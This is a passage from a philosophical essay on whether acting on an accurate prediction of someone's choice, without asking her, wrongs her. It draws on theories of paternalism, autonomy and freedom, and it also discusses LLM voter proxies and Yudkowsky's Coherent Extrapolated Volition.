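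Bob's annoyance is easier to understand if we compare him with Carl. Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to make such decisions. The person who decides for him may still refuse the operation, since forcing it on him might do more harm than good. Groll also thinks that someone can fall short of medical competence and still have enough of a picture of how his life should go for it to be good for him to get his way. If that is true of Carl, his will is what Groll calls substantially decisive, meaning that it settles the matter because following it is best for him. Bob's will ought to be structurally decisive. He has the authority to decide, so the doctor should treat his will like an order and not weigh it against his good at all, but she treated it as if it mattered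 only in the way Carl's does.

Groll compares orders with expert testimony. If you know that a claim is false, an expert's word gives you no reason to believe it. But you can have a reason to comply with a demand even when you know that complying will do no good, because of who made it. So an accurate predictor could replace Helen as an expert on what suits her, but it would not gain her authority to give the order, just as a clerk who can predict a general's every order does not gain the general's authority.

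Groll concludes that a person acts paternalistically when she acts for someone else's good but doesn't treat his will as structurally decisive. The dermatologist fits this definition, but Tom still doesn't.

### Taking over

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism as putting one's own judgment or agency in place of another person's, in a matter that is legitimately hers to control, on the grounds that one's own is likely to be better in some respect. On this definition, the paternalist need not be trying to do anyone good. One of Shiffrin's examples is a person who takes over someone else's question in an academic discussion because he wants to hear it put properly. Even if he used the exact words the questioner would have chosen, and the speaker gave the same answer, the questioner might fairly say that he had wanted to ask it himself.

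*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) describes this kind of intrusion as inserting one's own judgment between another person's judgment and what she chooses or does, which breaks the usual causal link between them. This describes Helen's case well. Cholbi adds that the paternalist must think his own judgment superior, because otherwise he could not believe that the substitution was warranted. The dermatologist seems to be a counterexample, because he thought his guess was exactly as good as Helen's answer and ten seconds quicker.

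Cholbi holds that the wrong of paternalism consists of both intruding on someone's agency and treating her as inferior, and he doubts that anyone can separate the two without losing sight of that wrong. In the central case, however, the person's agency is intruded on but she is not treated as inferior, so any wrong must lie in the intrusion alone. Shiffrin leaves room for this in a passage that Cornell quotes in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, where she allows that a paternalist may fail to respect a person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or the propriety of her controlling what is legitimately hers. The dermatologist did not doubt Helen's capacities, so if he went wrong, it was about whose decision it was.

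Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong in the way insults are. A paternalistic act offers someone a benefit while implying that the actor knows better than she does what will benefit her. Whether this is offensive depends on the context, whatever the actor's motives. He argues that being right is no defence, since a stranger who tells you, unprompted, that you dress badly has insulted you even if you do. So if the dermatologist insulted Helen, he can't excuse it by pointing out that he was right about her.

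It is less clear that there was an insult to excuse. Cornell holds that what an act expresses depends partly on the justifications available for it, and the dermatologist has an inoffensive one: "I knew you would say yes." This implies that he knows Helen's wishes as well as she does, but no better. Helen could also take it to mean that her answer was a formality, and she might reasonably mind that. But Cornell's definition covers only claims to know better. The closest he comes to her complaint is his remark that people value having choices partly as a sign that others respect them.

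Cornell's theory also has difficulty with cases where nobody can notice the insult. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, imagines a government that has long left people to run their own lives. Its ministers secretly come to believe that citizens can't look after themselves and restrict their choices for that reason, but give other reasons in public that everyone believes. On Cornell's theory the policies express no insult, so they are not paternalistic. Turner thinks this is absurd, and adds that the theory would also let a government remove the wrong through a long and successful campaign to make people hear interference as kindness. The same argument applies to Helen. If the dermatologist had passed off the second wound as part of the first, he would have expressed nothing to her, yet most people would think he had made matters worse.

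The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who gets into your house while you are at work, naps in your bed, and leaves everything undamaged and as he found it. You never learn of it. The nap neither benefits nor insults you, and you lose nothing by it, but it seems clear that the stranger wronged you. Ripstein argues that he did so by using your home for a purpose you had not authorized. Having a home or a body of your own means deciding what others may use it for, and damage is only one way of violating that authority. *Private Wrongs* (2016) bases an account of tort law, which deals with injuries between private persons, on this kind of authority over one's body and property.

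Ripstein's account applies to Tom as easily as to the dermatologist, because it doesn't depend on what either of them thought of the woman concerned or whether he meant to help her. But the nap example is persuasive partly because the intruder is a stranger and the owner would presumably have been appalled, and neither is true in Nora's office. If the sleeper were an old friend locked out of his flat, and you would have told him to lie down, the nap would seem much less like a violation. A follower of Ripstein can say that old friends have tacit permission, or that the wrong is still there but too small to notice. A skeptic can say that the wrong always depended on the owner's unwillingness. The example therefore shows that a person can be wronged without being harmed, but not that she can be wronged by something she would have welcomed.

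### Gifts and surprises

Some social practices, such as giving birthday presents, consist of doing things for people unasked, on a guess about what they would like, and these practices don't seem disrespectful. Groll anticipates this objection and suggests that people who give presents take themselves to have tacit permission, which a friend in effect withdraws if the giver insists on buying things she hates. A giver who relies on this permission does treat her friend's will as structurally decisive. If readers reject this reply, Groll is content to call giving presents paternalistic in his sense, since he doesn't hold that everything paternalistic in that sense is disrespectful.

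In a 2018 chapter, Groll argued that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Fatima, for example, is losing her hearing and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs at concerts. Her only way to get to a Napalm Death concert is in her friend Rob's car, so he hides the keys. Rob infringes her right because he does this to protect her hearing, but he would not infringe it if he did it to save petrol.

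Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, argues that Groll has misidentified the right at stake. In her example, Amy knows that her co-worker Sam enjoys reading, and she gives him a book for his birthday. She acts for his good, so she seems to infringe the right that Groll describes, even if she does so permissibly. But someone who permissibly infringes a right usually still owes something, such as an apology, and Amy owes Sam nothing of the kind. It is also implausible that Sam has waived the right, since he has said nothing to that effect and co-workers are not close enough for a waiver to be understood without being stated.

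Groll replies that people normally presume that others have implicitly authorized their kindnesses. Sheintul takes "authorized" here to mean much the same as "welcome". If being welcome is enough for authorization, the dermatologist had authorization, because Helen was glad to be rid of the mole, and the central case no longer supports the argument. But if authorization requires something from the recipient, it is hard to see what Sam did to provide it. Groll can't easily use the word in the loose sense for presents and the strict sense for surgery.

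Sheintul proposes a different right, a right against other people "taking over" matters that are legitimately one's own. Following the philosopher George Tsai, she holds that people can take over by interfering with someone's agency, intruding on it, circumventing it or replacing it, and she adds ignoring it to the list. If Sam had said that he disliked reading and wanted no books, and Amy had given him one hoping to change his mind, she would have wronged him by ignoring a decision that was his. When she gives a book to a keen reader, she doesn't take anything over. Sheintul claims only that if paternalism always infringes some right, it is this one. She doesn't commit herself to the right's existence.

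Sheintul's proposal is the more useful one for the central case. The right does not depend on why the other person acts, so it can still apply to Tom despite his selfish motive, and she includes health, the body and personal possessions among the matters that plausibly belong to a person. "Circumventing" is a fairly exact description of what happened to Helen. The proposal also explains why most presents are innocent. Amy spends her own money, and Sam can leave the book unread. Sabina's payments are a more awkward gift, because Ernest can't return money that has gone to his creditors. But the proposal depends heavily on a full account of which matters are a person's own, and Sheintul leaves that for another occasion. Tom violated the right only if Nora's authority over her books includes deciding each loan to a friend, which he would dispute.

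Cornell gives a harder example, in which a woman spends too many fine summer days at the office. One Friday her husband arrives there, having rented a sailboat, got food for the weekend and arranged with her secretary to move her meetings. She loves sailing and he is rather indifferent to it. When she says she needs to think about it, he takes her briefcase and steers her to the door over her meek protests. Cornell thinks this may well be permissible, and even romantic. He contrasts this husband with one who never forces anything but constantly nudges his wife to work less, by hiding her phone, getting their daughter to ring and say she misses her, and holding back messages from the office. The nudging seems worse to Cornell, although it is easier to resist, because it treats her as generally unable to run her life.

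He also denies that the sailing husband must be relying on implied consent, which he thinks is often a fiction in such cases. If he is right, a person who correctly predicts that another will enjoy it can take over her weekend without permission and not wrong her. This conflicts with the view that respect always requires asking. One could reply that asking would have spoiled the surprise, so the husband had a reason his wife could share for not asking, whereas the dermatologist would only have lost ten seconds, or that the wife had some chance to resist on the spot and Helen had none. These differences are real, but anyone who uses them to defend Helen's complaint gives up the general rule that respect requires asking.

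The remaining claim to be asked seems to vary with the relationship. Someone who has lived with you for twenty years may open your post from the gas company, and you might find it odd if he asked permission. A doctor may know you almost as well and still have to ask, because patients rely on doctors to do so. Darwall's idea fits this, since it concerns what particular people may claim from one another.

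### When the actor thinks highly of the person

The dermatologist respects Helen's judgment in the ordinary sense that he thinks she decides sensibly, which is partly how he knew what she would say. Groll's own account of when paternalism is wrong seems to favour the dermatologist. In Groll's example, Eleanor, who owns a large company, bans trans fats in the staff cafeteria for her employees' good, although a survey shows that they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees have petitioned for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither owner treats the employees' will as structurally decisive, but Groll thinks that only Eleanor does anything wrong, because she acts on the belief that her employees will judge badly. He therefore suggests that paternalism toward people with intact wills is impermissible when it stems partly from distrust of their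 judgment.

By that standard the dermatologist did nothing impermissible, since he is much more like Zella than like Eleanor. But Groll also considers a simpler account, on which paternalism is wrong because it bypasses someone whose will has authority over the matter. He isn't sure whether the distrust account should replace this one or supplement it, and he admits that the distrust account is less intuitive where the person clearly has a right to make the choice. Helen has a right to decide what a doctor cuts from her arm, whereas Zella's employees have no clear right to decide the cafeteria menu. Helen's complaint therefore has to rest on her authority, and Groll's better-known point about distrust doesn't support it.

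Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. Respecting someone's character means thinking well of it, while respecting her rights or decisions means letting them limit what you do, which requires no opinion about their merits. A lawyer can admire a judge's mind and still defy her ruling. So the dermatologist's high opinion of Helen doesn't answer the charge that he made a decision that was hers to make.

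People resent paternalism chiefly because it suggests they are foolish or weak. The dermatologist suggested nothing of the sort, which makes what he did much less offensive. Some readers will feel that it therefore wasn't an insult at all, and they have a point about the word. "Insult" fits the cases of Eleanor and the nudging husband, but applying it to the dermatologist may make his act sound more serious than it was. Ripstein's description, that he used something without authorization, is more accurate and sounds less grave.

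### Obeying a predicted will

Bob's doctor went wrong by weighing Bob's wish along with everything else that affected Bob's good. A predictor could avoid that mistake. Suppose the dermatologist had resolved to do whatever Helen would choose, so that if he had predicted that she would refuse, he would have left the mole alone even though he thought removal wiser. He would then be treating her predicted will much as Groll wants a doctor to treat Bob's actual will.

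Groll leaves some room for this. He mentions in a footnote that one could frame the test in terms of what the actor *takes* the other person's will to be, and he doesn't choose between the versions. His definition also doesn't obviously require anyone to speak. If Bob had made up his mind and his doctor had learned of it from his diary, she could presumably treat his decision as settling the matter. But Groll holds that nobody can treat a person's will as structurally decisive on a matter she has no view about, because there is no will to defer to. Helen hadn't noticed the second mole, so on this reading even the most scrupulous predictor misses the standard in her case, though he would meet it with a patient who had silently decided.

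Even if Helen's stable preferences and settled way of making such choices are her will, as a defender of prediction may argue, a dermatologist who follows them without asking her still has a good deal to decide. Her answer might depend on whether he mentions the scar first, or she might say yes lying on the table but no if she could go home and think about it. If her answers would differ, he has to pick the one that counts, and he also has to decide how sure he must be before he goes ahead. Helen would settle all this by answering, whether or not she had thought about it, but if he predicts her answer instead, he settles it himself, however faithfully he means to follow her.

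Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, similarly draws on Groll to distinguish who makes a decision from whose preferences prevail. Some laws direct the guardian of a person who lacks capacity to choose as that person would have chosen. Barclay still counts this as deciding for someone, because the guardian makes the decision. But she thinks that for some people with severe cognitive disabilities, it can show more respect than insisting that they decide. An excellent predictor is in the position of such a guardian, which is fine for Carl, but Helen doesn't need one.

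This assumes that a person's will can exclude other considerations, as an order does. In *Paternalism and Exclusion*, van Oosterum (2024) doubts that it can. Groll's idea descends from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described reasons for not acting on certain other reasons. Raz's example is Ann, a banker so tired after a long day that she has reason not to act on her own assessment of an investment, however good it looks. If a competent person's will excludes every reason concerning his own good, van Oosterum argues, then nobody may stop a young man from killing himself over a passing disappointment, even though the young man knows he will probably change his mind. If a large enough benefit can defeat the exclusion, the will is only one weighty consideration among others, and the idea of exclusion adds nothing. Limiting the exclusion to some kinds of benefit looks arbitrary to van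 Oosterum, who would rather weigh autonomy and well-being directly against each other.

The suicide case doesn't weaken the claim that Helen was disrespected, because her good and her wishes agreed, but van Oosterum's alternative may. If Helen's authority over her arm is one reason to be weighed with others, we have to say how much it weighs when the result is the one she would have chosen. On Groll's view, the dermatologist needed Helen's decision whatever it would have been, and he didn't have it. If her authority doesn't exclude other reasons from consideration, her defender has to identify something she lost by not making the choice herself.

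## What a person loses when others reliably choose what she would have chosen

Helen's complaint so far is about how the dermatologist treated her. Another question is what she would have gained by choosing, and whether a correct prediction gave it to her anyway.

### What choices are good for

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon begins with ordering in a restaurant. He wants food he will like, and he will probably get it if what arrives depends on what he says after reading the menu. He calls this the predictive or instrumental value of choice. On this account his order is a kind of prediction, and a poor one if he is drunk or trying to show off his French. At an exotic restaurant he may eat better if his more sophisticated friends order for him. A friend who could reliably name the dish he would have picked would get him the same meal, even when his pick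 would have been a mistake, so he would have no instrumental reason to order for himself.

People also have reasons for choosing that don't depend on getting a better result. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she picked it. His choice has what he calls demonstrative value, because it shows that he remembers what she enjoys and was willing to take trouble over it. The same present would not show her this if an assistant who knew him perfectly had bought it. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better. A perfect predictor could give him part of what he wants, such as furniture that reflects his taste, but he would not have exercised that taste in choosing it.

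Choosing has symbolic value where everyone expects competent people to decide for themselves, because someone without a choice appears incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even a worse one, to avoid publicly admitting that he knows little about food. He would have this reason even if his friends could guess his order accurately. He would lose it if the waiter brought every diner a predicted dish, because then nobody would look ignorant.

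Perfect prediction therefore removes the instrumental reason for choosing but leaves much of the other two reasons, where they apply. They hardly apply to Helen, who had no wish to express herself by having a mole removed. She might wonder why the dermatologist asks his other patients and not her, but it is not humiliating that he knows her well enough to skip the question. Nora may have lost slightly more, because lending a friend a book is a small act of generosity and Tom gave her no chance to do it. Scanlon does not claim that his list is complete, and he adds that people sometimes want a matter *not* to depend on them. He might prefer, for example, to have no say in whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger.

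People also disagree about how much a given choice is worth. Scanlon finds it trivial if a buzzer or the threat of a fine pushes him into wearing a seat belt, while others regard this as a real loss. He distinguishes a choice's value to a particular person, given her values and her skill at choosing, from its "normalized" value, a rough estimate for a whole category of choices. He says moral argument mostly relies on normalized values because it usually concerns general principles and institutions, and because nobody knows the individual values. An accurate predictor weakens the second reason. The dermatologist might learn from it that Helen attaches almost no importance to deciding about moles. But predicting how much each patient cares about deciding is separate from predicting what she would decide, and probably harder. Experimenters have tried to measure how much people care by seeing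 what they will pay to keep control.

Asking alone does not secure these values either. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* begins with a person rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms he has no time to read. His click is almost no evidence of what will suit him or what he cares about. If the dermatologist's way of asking had been to hand Helen four pages of small print, she would have lost very little when he guessed instead.

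### Being the author of one's life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats choosing as part of an ideal of autonomy, in which a person is "part author" of her own life and shapes it through successive decisions. For this she needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz gives the example of a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough food, but who is not autonomous because he can decide only trivial things, like when to eat and sleep.

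A person whose every wish others predict and fulfil is far better off than the man in the pit, but she may have as little to decide. Raz distinguishes autonomy from self-realization, the full development of a person's valuable capacities, and notes that someone could stumble or be manipulated into a life of self-realization. So a life can suit a person very well without being her own work. Enoch similarly contrasts being a part-author of one's life story with being only its passive protagonist.

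Suppose two women have the same job and the same friends in the same town. One chose all this herself, while the other's relatives arranged each part of it by correctly predicting what she would choose. Raz would presumably count only the first as the author of her life, but the second woman's values still shaped hers, since her relatives would have arranged a different life if her values had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as a capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. The second woman may keep that capacity and live in accordance with her own motives, but she rarely uses the capacity.

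The relatives also face a difficulty that the dermatologist doesn't. People change through choosing, because they regret some decisions and discover what they are good at through others. After ten years of arrangements, the relatives could predict what the woman would choose as she is now, or what she would choose if she had been making her own decisions all along. These predictions may differ, because making those decisions could have changed what she wants. The assumption that she gets exactly what she would have chosen is therefore clear enough for one decision but unclear for a whole life.

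Authorship is a good objection to replacing a person's choices with predictions throughout her life, but a weak objection to doing it once. A patient is no less the author of her life because a dermatologist removed one mole without asking. Raz's argument would count against him only if the removal were a small part of a much larger pattern of such decisions, and so far it isn't.

### When there is nothing yet to predict

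The relatives in that story assume there is already a fact about what would suit the woman and that they only have to find it. Some philosophers think a person partly settles what is good for her by deciding. If so, there may sometimes be no fact for the relatives to find until she decides.

One version of this idea is that an autonomous person determines what is best for her through her desires and goals, and does not merely know it better than others do. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, calls this the "agent-constitution of the good". If a diabetic autonomously chooses not to take insulin, then on this view taking it is not in her interest, whether or not anyone may force it on her. Kious argues that the view is false and that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good even where it seems to depend only on their aims. He thinks the view looks true because, in private decisions,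 people typically fail to notice what else constrains a person's good.

Even if Kious is wrong, agent-constitution poses little obstacle to predicting what is good for someone. Helen had her aims before the dermatologist picked up the scalpel, so he could have learned them and worked out what was good for her. Agent-constitution would prevent this only if the act of deciding contributed something that her earlier aims did not.

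The idea that choosing an option can make it better for the chooser is most plausible when neither option is better to begin with. Suppose Marta has offers from an orchestra and a school, and could live well with either. Ruth Chang has argued that in such cases a person can give herself a reason for one option by committing to it. If Marta commits to the orchestra, it becomes the better life for her partly because of that commitment. Limited to such cases, the idea seems to avoid Kious's criticism, since it doesn't imply that refusing insulin can become good for someone just because she refuses it.

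If Marta's brother correctly predicts that she would choose the orchestra and accepts on her behalf, she has not committed herself to it, even though she would have done so by choosing it herself. She may still commit herself once she gets there, as people often do to lives they did not pick. But her brother cannot make that commitment for her, and she would be making it with only one option still open.

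In *Autonomy and Settling*, Terlazzo (2015) argues against paternalism by appealing to the value of settling. She draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who defends settling some matters so that one can plan and strive within them. Her argument rests on well-being instead of a right to autonomy, and she uses it to explain why adults but not children are exempt from paternalism, presumably because children have settled much less. In her view, commitments can change, but giving one up also matters to a person's sense of who she is, so having once been a Catholic means more than having once eaten kale occasionally.

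On this argument, someone who acts on predictions can respect the commitments a person has already settled on, and may do it better than a clumsy questioner would. But where she has settled nothing, he has to decide for her. He may also predict that she is about to lose her faith and quietly take her off the parish list to spare her an awkward conversation, which puts her outside the Church without her having chosen to leave. But most everyday choices are more like eating kale than leaving a religion, and Terlazzo allows that her argument has less force there, though she thinks it may count against even trivial paternalism.

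### Locked doors and kindly masters

Political philosophers have a similar disagreement about freedom. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen imagines that Kim has decided to spend Sunday at home. In one version he does so. In another, thugs order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him severely if he goes out. Kim stays home either way, but Sen thinks he is plainly less free in the second version. Sen calls where Kim ends up the culmination outcome, and it is the same in both versions. The comprehensive outcome differs because it also includes how Kim came to be there and whether he chose it from among alternatives.

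The thugs would have kept Kim inside even if he had wanted to leave, so they differ from the dermatologist. A closer parallel is a door that locks only on days when its maker correctly predicts that Kim won't want to go out, so he never finds it locked when he tries to leave. Isaiah Berlin held that freedom depends on how many doors are open, including those a person has no wish to go through. On that view Kim loses something each time the door locks, but a skeptic can answer that it would have been open if he had wanted to use it.

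Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican idea of freedom, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in her choices. He calls this capacity domination. On this view, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, since he can do what he likes only as long as the master lets him. If freedom required only the absence of interference, Pettit argues, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, which seems absurd.

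Accurate prediction poses some difficulty for this account. In 1997 Pettit said that interference isn't arbitrary if something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people affected, and an accurate predictor could be designed to do that. His later work puts more weight on control. *On the People's Terms* (2012) describes a person who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over at once, he doesn't dominate the drinker, because he is following the drinker's instructions. A friend who hid the key because he correctly predicted that the drinker would want him to would be acting without instructions, so the drinker would have none to change.

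Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that power reduces freedom when its holder is very unlikely to use it. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could easily subdue his neighbours but has no wish to, and goes off to live alone. Carter and Kramer can explain much of what is wrong with the kindly master without a special notion of domination, because a slave who has to flatter him cannot be rude and go unpunished, which is an ordinary loss of freedom. Helen did not have to flatter anyone. If Carter and Kramer are right, she lost little or no freedom through the dermatologist's power to decide for her, since he would not have used it against her wishes. Niko Kolodny argues instead that the trouble with having a master is mainly being his inferior. That explains why borrowing between friends seems harmless, since Nora could as easily help herself to Tom's books.

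Pettit's account also fits Helen's case poorly because, unlike the slave, she can complain about the dermatologist, sue him or find another. It fits better where one body acts on predictions about everybody and answers to nobody, as in Enoch's dictatorship, whose policies match all its subjects' deep commitments. Enoch concedes that the match would count in the dictatorship's favour. But he thinks it ludicrous for one side in a political deadlock to coerce the other and then claim that the losers have lost no liberty because the policy fits their own deeper commitments. He concludes that theories basing political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless. One could object that citizens of a large democracy have hardly more control than the dictator's subjects, since a single vote almost never decides anything. If they have something those subjects lack, it must come from taking part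 on equal terms, or from being able, together, to remove the government.

### Predicted votes

This question has begun to arise in practice. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues (2024) trained language models to act as "digital twins" that predict an individual citizen's political preferences. They used data from an experiment in which people jointly put together a government programme during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their results suggest that the trained models captured more about a person's views than her political camp would indicate. Adding the predictions to a random sample of citizens also gave better estimates of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. They present the twins as assistants that extend each voter's ability to participate.

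Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that LLM proxies for voters are reliable, but ask what would be lost even if they were. They grant that politicians often represent voters badly and that proxies might do it more faithfully, with little effort from anyone, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they argue that nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine. Proxies built from a survey also capture people's views only as they were on the day of the survey. Repeated surveys would fix that, but would not replace meeting opponents, seeing a question from their side and changing one's mind. Lazar and Manuali value this for its own sake, as well as for the better-considered opinions it produces. They also suspect that deliberation among proxies would bring out less information and fewer new ideas, since political visionaries find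 their proposals by taking part in public life.

Another objection is that the losing side may have no reason to accept the result. It seems stronger against systems in which a language model writes a consensus statement, because nobody can inspect how the model got from people's views to the text. If the proxies simply vote and the majority wins, anyone can check the count. But the losers cannot easily check whether the proxies voted as the people they represent would have, and in a close election they would have good reason to ask.

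Some projects ask people to approve the result afterwards. Lazar and Manuali describe one, Generative Social Choice, in which the language model GPT-4 predicted participants' preferences and wrote statements to represent them. When asked about the statement assigned to them, 84 per cent of participants said it captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali argue that people would be more discriminating if more were at stake, and might prefer other statements that nobody showed them. They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, though they could help citizens to inform themselves and hold leaders to account.

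### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that the first superintelligent AI should be built to work out what humankind would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were, and to act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his volition is for box B, and that handing him box A would not help him.

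Yudkowsky puts strict limits on how far people should extrapolate each other's wishes. A friend helping Fred should not extrapolate further than Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Enoch sets a similar limit. Someone who corrects a slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty, but not if she insists that it isn't a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, because one that warned against a foolish wish and then simply obeyed it could kill the person who made the wish.

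Under the proposal, the approval comes mainly from extrapolated people. If humankind's extrapolated wishes were against having such a system, it would replace itself with something else or shut down. In a mailing-list post of June 2004, Yudkowsky denied that the collective volition is something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy, and described starting the AI as an act that manifests an approximation of that volition. If he is right, the people living under the system are carrying out their own decision, but it is one they would have made under certain conditions and have not actually made. Enoch rejects this kind of justification for political authority.

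Actual people have a say at a few points. The programmers may halt the project before it becomes irrevocable, but they may not steer it. Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. He is unsure whether this is necessary, and he worries about giving people today a veto over the future, since many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000. The veto belongs to the programmers or to someone they appoint, and individuals cannot opt out of the initial arrangement. When a libertarian correspondent objected, Yudkowsky replied that a collective system could later turn itself into one that gives each person her own way, while the reverse change would be impossible.

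He leaves room for decisions that people have not made yet. Where the extrapolation gives no clear answer, the AI should keep options open, and he expects direct voting to take over once people's decisions match their volitions. Until then, he would want the AI to give emergency help but not decide humanity's future. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part in the extrapolation, but guesses that the plan could work without this. If the system did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind, because he needs to make his own decisions to grow up and vote. He also thinks people should not consult it about their philosophy, because they might one day ask themselves what they want and find that they know no way to answer except by asking the system.

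## The consequentialist case that nothing is lost when the prediction is right

Helen seems to have lost very little by not deciding about the second mole herself, and a consequentialist can say that she lost nothing. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, defines consequentialism as the view that a choice is right because it promotes what is good, from a neutral point of view, better than the alternatives. Combined with the idea that people's lives go well when they go well by their own lights, this gives a short argument about the central case:

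1. Whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are.
2. Results are good for a person to the extent that her life goes as she wants it to.
3. If someone correctly predicts what she wants and acts on it, her life goes as it would have gone if he had asked.
4. The results are therefore as good for her as if he had asked.
5. Failing to ask her therefore costs nothing in itself.

The words "in itself" allow for reasons to ask that go beyond this occasion, such as the risk of error, the usefulness of firm rules and patients' trust in their doctors. These may be good reasons for the dermatologist to make a habit of asking, but they don't show that Helen lost anything.

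If people should do whatever has the best results, and asking would have wasted ten seconds, then not asking was slightly better, not merely excusable. Some readers will think this shows that the argument leaves something out. A defender can answer that many everyday questions aren't worth asking, and that a waiter who checked every item of a regular customer's usual order would soon annoy the customer.

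A consequentialist need not accept the second step. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, notes that only pleasure counts for a follower of Jeremy Bentham, so choosing matters only because people tend to know what pleases them or because they enjoy choosing. Mill seems to have thought that living by one's own values is part of happiness. A follower of Mill could therefore judge acts by their results and still think that Helen lost something, though the loss over one mole would be tiny.

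### How far its defenders go

The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that governments should ban cigarettes and make restaurants serve smaller portions, because people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends and education hasn't fixed this. She compares such laws to grabbing the arm of a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. The laws should serve people's own goals, and she judges them only by whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including the annoyance they cause. Often they annoy nobody, and Conly herself is glad that someone else decides how pure her tap water must be, because it leaves her free to think about things that interest her.

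But Conly's case for interfering depends on people choosing badly. She says the ideal remedy would be to tell them about their mistake, and she turns to force because telling them often fails. Helen was not about to make a mistake, and telling her about the mole would have taken ten seconds. Conly also would not interfere with choices that people value making themselves. People want to find their own partners, and some want to cook their own dinner even though a chef would do it better.

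Jason Hanna comes closer to the central case in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). According to Andrew I. Cohen's review of the book, Hanna holds that serving some of a person's interests always counts in favour of an intervention. He thinks intervening is permissible when it is in her best interest, all things considered, and wrongs no third party. He denies that such an intervention can still wrongly disrespect her autonomy. On this view, the dermatologist did nothing wrong if removing the second mole was best for Helen. However, Hanna's test concerns her interests, so the accuracy of the prediction does not itself matter. He could reach the same verdict about a patient who would have refused, if removal was best for her. Nor does his argument cover Tom, who took Nora's book for his own sake.

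Danny Scoccia's view is more guarded. In *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism* (2013), he contrasts choice-based and preference-based accounts of the right to autonomy and defends a hybrid of the two. If the right protects Helen's choices, the dermatologist took one from her, but if it protects her preferences, he complied with them. Scoccia also argues against the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the right is absolute, so that no benefit to a person can justify overriding her informed choice. That a large benefit can outweigh the right doesn't mean the right lapses whenever someone guesses correctly, and saving ten seconds is not a large benefit.

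A claim by Derek Parfit fits the central case more exactly. Groll quotes him as saying that we respect other people's autonomy, and avoid paternalism, when we help them achieve their desires or aims. Groll denies that this is always true. He offers the example of Bob, whose doctor does what Bob wants only because she has decided it is best for him.

### The wish to be asked

Many people want to be asked, whatever their answer would be. A consequentialist can treat this wish as another preference that an accurate predictor would take into account, much as Enoch's ideal adviser takes account of the colleague's resentment.

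Suppose the dermatologist has two more patients, Joan and Agnes, each with a second mole that she would agree to have removed. Joan wants to make the decision herself, while Agnes doesn't care who makes it. If he predicts only their answers, he will remove both moles without asking, which Joan would mind. If he predicts how each would rank everything he might do, he will find that Joan prefers to be asked before the removal, so he will ask her. Agnes ranks the two options equally, so he will go ahead without asking.

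This explains why Joan would be right to be annoyed, without giving her any special right to decide. But it also means that prediction can't replace asking in her case, because her wish can be met only by asking her. However accurate the predictor is, following it in her case means asking her. Philosophers have had a similar dispute over whether a patient would have wanted anyone to use a patient preference predictor.

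Joan wants her answer to settle whether the mole is removed, not just to be asked. If the dermatologist asked only to spare her feelings, and meant to remove the mole whatever she said, he would not be giving her what she wants. He can satisfy her only by letting her answer settle it, which is how he would act if he thought she had a right to decide.

It is also unclear how much weight a consequentialist should give Joan's wish to be asked. She minds being bypassed because she believes the decision is hers. If she is wrong about that, her wish rests on a mistake, and consequentialists such as Conly discount choices that rest on mistakes. They can still count how upset she would be, but she won't be upset if she never finds out. To count bypassing her as a loss even then, they must hold that frustrating someone's preference is bad for them even if they never notice.

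Darwall doubts that getting what one wants is the same as faring well. Environmentalists work for results that will come after their deaths, and it is hard to see how those results could benefit them in proportion to how much they care. He conjectures that preference-based versions of utilitarianism became popular for another reason, namely that people seem to have a claim to a kind of "vote" on what concerns them. If he is right, the second step of the argument owes much of its appeal to an idea that conflicts with the conclusion, since a correct prediction of Helen's vote is not her vote. But his conjecture is about what attracts people to the theory, and someone can believe that satisfying preferences is good for people without thinking about votes.

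### The person who doesn't mind

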